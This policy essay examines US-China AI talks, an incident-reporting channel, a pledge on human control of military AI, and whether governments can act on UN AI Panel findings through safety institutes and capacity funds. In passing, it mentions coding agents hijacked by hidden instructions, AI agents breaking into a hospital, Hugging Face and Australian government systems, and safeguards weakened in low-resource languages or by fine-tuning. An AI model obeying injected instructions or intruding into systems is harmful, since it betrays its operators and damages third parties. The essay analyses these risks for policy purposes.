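American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let it lapse. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seemed to treat the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw them more as a specialised channel for managing risk.

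Unofficial talks continued. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019, and Tech Policy Press credits their talks with helping to prepare the 2024 meeting. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept the talks going, because both governments recognise that AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

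*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos led to quiet discussions before Trump visited Beijing in May. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thought the dialogue could succeed where earlier ones had failed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

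China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks gave it a regular place on the agenda, but also made it easier for either side to trade a concession on AI safety for one on tariffs or chips.

At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also lists the dialogue and the channel as the agreed results. *China and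 the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

The incident channel suits two governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, officials in Beijing could easily take it for an attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. Neither side has to slow its AI development, and both gain about equally. The weakness is that each government decides what to report. A government may not know about a break-in until the company tells it, and may prefer to keep an embarrassing one quiet.

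Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences. Each side could worry that the exchange would help the other more, because a good test for hacking ability also shows a developer which skills its model still lacks. In July, a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

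Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

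Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to verify because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a target or just approved the software's suggestion without thinking. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI, so the Panel cannot help with verification and the pledge cannot be a response to its findings.

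Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that this did not affect the military pledge. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade would be much easier to settle than AI and chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

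Although the assessments did not bring about these talks, they could still be useful in them. The two governments need a common definition of an incident before they can report one to each other. Either may find it easier to accept a definition from a panel with American and Chinese members than one from its rival. But American officials would first have to be willing to use the work of a body their government voted against.

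Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum modelled partly on U.S.-Chinese military talks about safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. The AI dialogue has a narrow subject, and both governments are interested for the moment, but it has no fixed schedule beyond the leaders' meetings.

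The United States and China may struggle to use international scientific assessments of AI even if they want to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither side yet has an institution that combines the technical skill to evaluate models, authority over national security, and the ability to coordinate diplomacy. An American official might receive an urgent warning about a Chinese model and have nobody in the same agency who could judge whether it was true.

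## Governments' capacity to use the findings

A government can believe an assessment and want to respond, yet do nothing because nobody on its staff can do the work. State capacity here means the people, access, legal powers and influence a government needs to turn a finding into a decision. The US and Chinese governments have gaps in this capacity, and most other governments have much larger ones.

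### What it takes to act

Suppose the central bank of a small country plans to buy coding agents from an American company, and a new assessment warns that hidden instructions can hijack such agents. Somebody has to understand the evidence well enough to tell whether it applies to this product, since the researchers may have tested an older model. Engineers then have to try the attack on the bank's own systems, which requires access to the model. To test the model before it goes on sale, they need the developer's permission.

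If the agents do badly in the test, the government can stop the bank from buying them. To make the developer fix them, the government needs legal authority over a company that may have no office or assets in the country. It also needs bargaining power, because the company can stop selling there if it dislikes the order.

At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse and lose very little. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. That threat is more credible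 from a member of the EU, which has about 450 million people.

Small countries could gain bargaining power by agreeing on a common test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs a developer $4 million and that the developer earns $1 million from selling a model in each of 15 small countries. If every country required its own test, the developer would have to spend $60 million to earn $15 million, so it would leave all of them. If all 15 accepted the result of one test, it would spend only $4 million and would probably stay. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the summary of a February meeting, recommends such mutual recognition to lower the cost of complying with many sets of rules.

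### Who lacks capacity

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. It added that most governments in advanced economies don't have enough technical staff to keep up with the technology. Its source for the second claim is an article from 2024, when the oldest AI safety institutes were only months old, so staffing may have improved a little since.

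Poorer countries have less capacity to use the findings. The Panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the main discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) adds that many states have no facilities for safety testing.

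The Geneva Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. But delegates still need people in their own governments who can use the Panel's report.

Governments cannot rely entirely on tests done in other countries. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. It also notes that an AI scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile money, which a safeguard designed for American users could miss. Kenya's government may therefore need more evidence than a British test provides.

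*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before an AI system is deployed. OECD members are mostly rich countries that could afford to require one, so this looks more like a lack of will than a lack of capacity.

### What governments asked for before Geneva

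In the consultation before the UN Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the 1,532 written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. So some of the people who put safety first probably live in poorer countries whose governments put capacity first.

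One explanation is that governments have different needs from the other groups. A campaigner can ask for safe AI without testing anything, but a ministry needs staff and equipment before it can enforce a safety rule. If so, the two rankings hardly conflict, because a government that asks for capacity may be asking for the means to make AI safe.

Aneja and Gupta are more critical, arguing that the focus on capacity assumes more AI is always desirable and obscures questions about who profits and whether AI helps development at all. Governments are also comfortable discussing capacity-building, since a training programme does not restrict what their police may do with AI. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue fits this reading fairly well. Its four areas of emerging agreement cover AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights and cooperation. None is about dangerous capabilities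 or keeping control of AI, although safe and secure AI was one of the meeting's four themes.

The third explanation is distrust. ITU itself says that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, and that the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. A government with little say may want its own experts before it accepts anybody else's standards. In its submission to the consultation, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks for "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate law that every country has duties but richer ones must do more. The submission is only indirect evidence of what governments think, because the Forum speaks for civil society. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* also mentions the risk of developing countries being locked into particular regulations.

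Each of the three explanations is probably true of some governments, and spending would help to tell them apart. A government that wants capacity for safety is likely to spend some of the money on hiring people who can test models. One that is avoiding the subject will spend it all on data centres and adoption. One that distrusts foreign rules would probably accept similar rules if it had helped to write them.

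### National institutes as translators

An international assessment describes AI in general, so someone has to work out what it means for a particular model, ministry or power grid. National AI safety and security institutes increasingly do this for the most advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The institutes' engineers try to get models to help with cyberattacks or weapons, check whether the safeguards work, and report to officials who could not run such tests themselves.

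The published figures on their resources are from different years and measure different things, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Body | Staff or money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million from Congress (2024) | By agreement with five developers |
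| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, with many duties besides testing (2025) | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | By agreement |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (announced in 2025) | By agreement |

Britain's institute is the best funded of those that mainly test models, and its yearly budget is roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. That budget may be enough to check the most important claims about a few models, but it would not cover thorough testing of every new model, particularly as the institutes have to hire from the same small group of engineers as the companies.

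A government can have people who understand the evidence and still give them little say in decisions. The American centre, which runs the Commerce Department's tests of unreleased models, has good access but an uncertain role. The executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the new scheme for early access and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would feed into the centre's evaluations or run alongside them.

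Legal authority gives the EU's AI Office more leverage to get information from companies. When its staff decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, the Commission could send formal requests. An institute that works by agreement could have asked again, but without the threat of a fine.

### How climate advisers do the same job

Governments have had national bodies to interpret scientific assessments for longer in climate policy than in AI policy. Parliament created Britain's Climate Change Committee in 2008. Ministers must consider its advice before they set each five-year limit on emissions, explain why if they choose a different limit from the one it recommends, and respond to its yearly progress reports.

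Britain's net zero target shows what the Climate Change Committee adds to an IPCC report. The IPCC's 1.5°C report gave a global average, which left open which countries should cut emissions faster. The committee studied British homes, transport, farms and power stations, then gave ministers a target they could put before Parliament, net zero by 2050 at an estimated yearly cost of 1% to 2% of GDP.

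Advisory bodies can influence policy in middle-income countries too. In early 2021 the South African government published a draft target for 2030 emissions of 398 to 440 million tonnes. The Presidential Climate Commission, a new advisory body, recommended 350 to 420 million, and the cabinet adopted that range. The change from the draft is good evidence that the advice influenced the decision.

Governments may still reject their scientific advisers' recommendations. In 2023 the EU's scientific advisory board on climate recommended cutting emissions by 90% to 95% by 2040. Governments settled on 90% and allowed countries to achieve part of it by paying for cuts abroad, which the board had advised against.

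AI institutes have a harder job than climate advisers in one respect, because the AI assessments contain no global limit from which a country could work out its share. They also started with a weaker position in government. British ministers set up their AI institute inside a department, without a law requiring them to respond to it as they must to the Climate Change Committee. A similar duty would be easy to create, and would require ministers who did not act on a warning about AI agents to explain why publicly.

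### Whose evidence an assessment contains

A ministry will find an assessment harder to use if the evidence comes from countries unlike its own. In 2011 Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar found that Europeans and North Americans made up more than three quarters of the people who wrote the IPCC's first four sets of reports, and that 45% of countries had never had an author. The share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition has since risen considerably, to 44% of those chosen for the sixth set of reports and 51% for the seventh.

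Changing who writes an assessment does not change the research available to assess, however. In 2021, Callaghan and colleagues used machine learning to sort about 100,000 studies of climate impacts. They found that strong evidence of impacts linked to human-caused warming was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Overland and colleagues estimated that research on Africa received less than 4% of the world's funding for climate research between 1990 and 2019, and that most of this money went to institutions in Europe and the United States.

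The imbalance also affects the options that assessments present to governments. In 2024 a group of Indian researchers examined 556 of the emissions pathways in the IPCC's latest reports. In all of them, average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia were still below the world average in 2050. Modelling teams in rich countries had produced most of the pathways. An Indian minister could reasonably object to a climate plan that assumes Indians stay relatively poor. These studies measure gaps in the evidence, but they do not show how much more governments would have done if the gaps had been smaller.

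The UN Panel on AI started with a better geographic balance among its members than the early IPCC. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, though at least three of the eight work at universities in Europe or North America. The Panel has the same imbalance in its sources, and acknowledges that economic studies of AI mostly cover advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Results differ even among rich countries. Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen relative to that of other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. A labour ministry in Ghana has little basis for predicting which result to expect.

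### Proposed remedies and their funding

The largest proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. The UN's advisory body suggested it in 2024, and a later UN report set out ways to finance it voluntarily. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue, according to United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. In July he was about to present recommendations, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. In late November, when Guterres had five weeks left in office, the fund was still a proposal.

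The new fund's $3 billion target is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest every day and a half this year. But it is almost 350 times what the UN has raised for similar work through its Digital Cooperation Fund. That fund began receiving money in late 2023 and had total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to UNDP's *DCF 2025 annual report* (2026).

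The regional pools of chips proposed at Bridgetown would give every country a basic level of computing power, using the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI. Xinhua's account of the proposal mentions no sum. So far, the computing power that poorer countries can count on is mostly national. India's government approved about $1.25 billion for its AI programme in 2024 and aims to offer more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) describes an Indian proposal for Maitri, a platform for shared access to computing power.

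Shared chips would help countries build and run their own AI systems, but would be less useful to a government that wants to check the assessors' warnings, because chips don't give it access to closed models.

Another UN project is a network of centres that exchange knowledge on building AI capacity. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that had nominated institutions by February, including Brazil, China, Kenya and Vietnam, and by July there were more than 20. Nominating an existing institution requires little of a government, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much new capacity the network will create. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data to a separate network for research on AI safety in the global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. This support is useful,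 but researchers who are supposed to check AI companies will depend partly on one of them.

Shared testing is closer to working than shared computing. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with agreed risk categories and minimum disclosure rules. The Dialogue does not negotiate, so it could not adopt the framework, and it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. But nine countries and the EU had formed a network of AI institutes in 2024, with Kenya as its only African member. In 2025 they jointly tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker than in English. They needed no global fund because each government was already paying its own testers.

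The UN Panel's second thematic brief, published the day before the Bridgetown summit, also favours modest projects. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's view that countries can benefit without a frontier model, by using existing AI systems, adapting open models or building their own. The Panel found that data are the most reusable investment in AI capacity but currently attract the least money. It also points to test questions written with native speakers, which let a country see how well a model works in its own languages, according to a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

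The Panel goes too far when it says that countries taking this route can avoid many of the risks of AI. In its own July report, the Panel warned that adapting an open model can weaken or remove the model's safeguards. A country also can't avoid other people's agents by choosing its own systems carefully. Hugging Face and the Australian government had not bought the agents that got into their systems.
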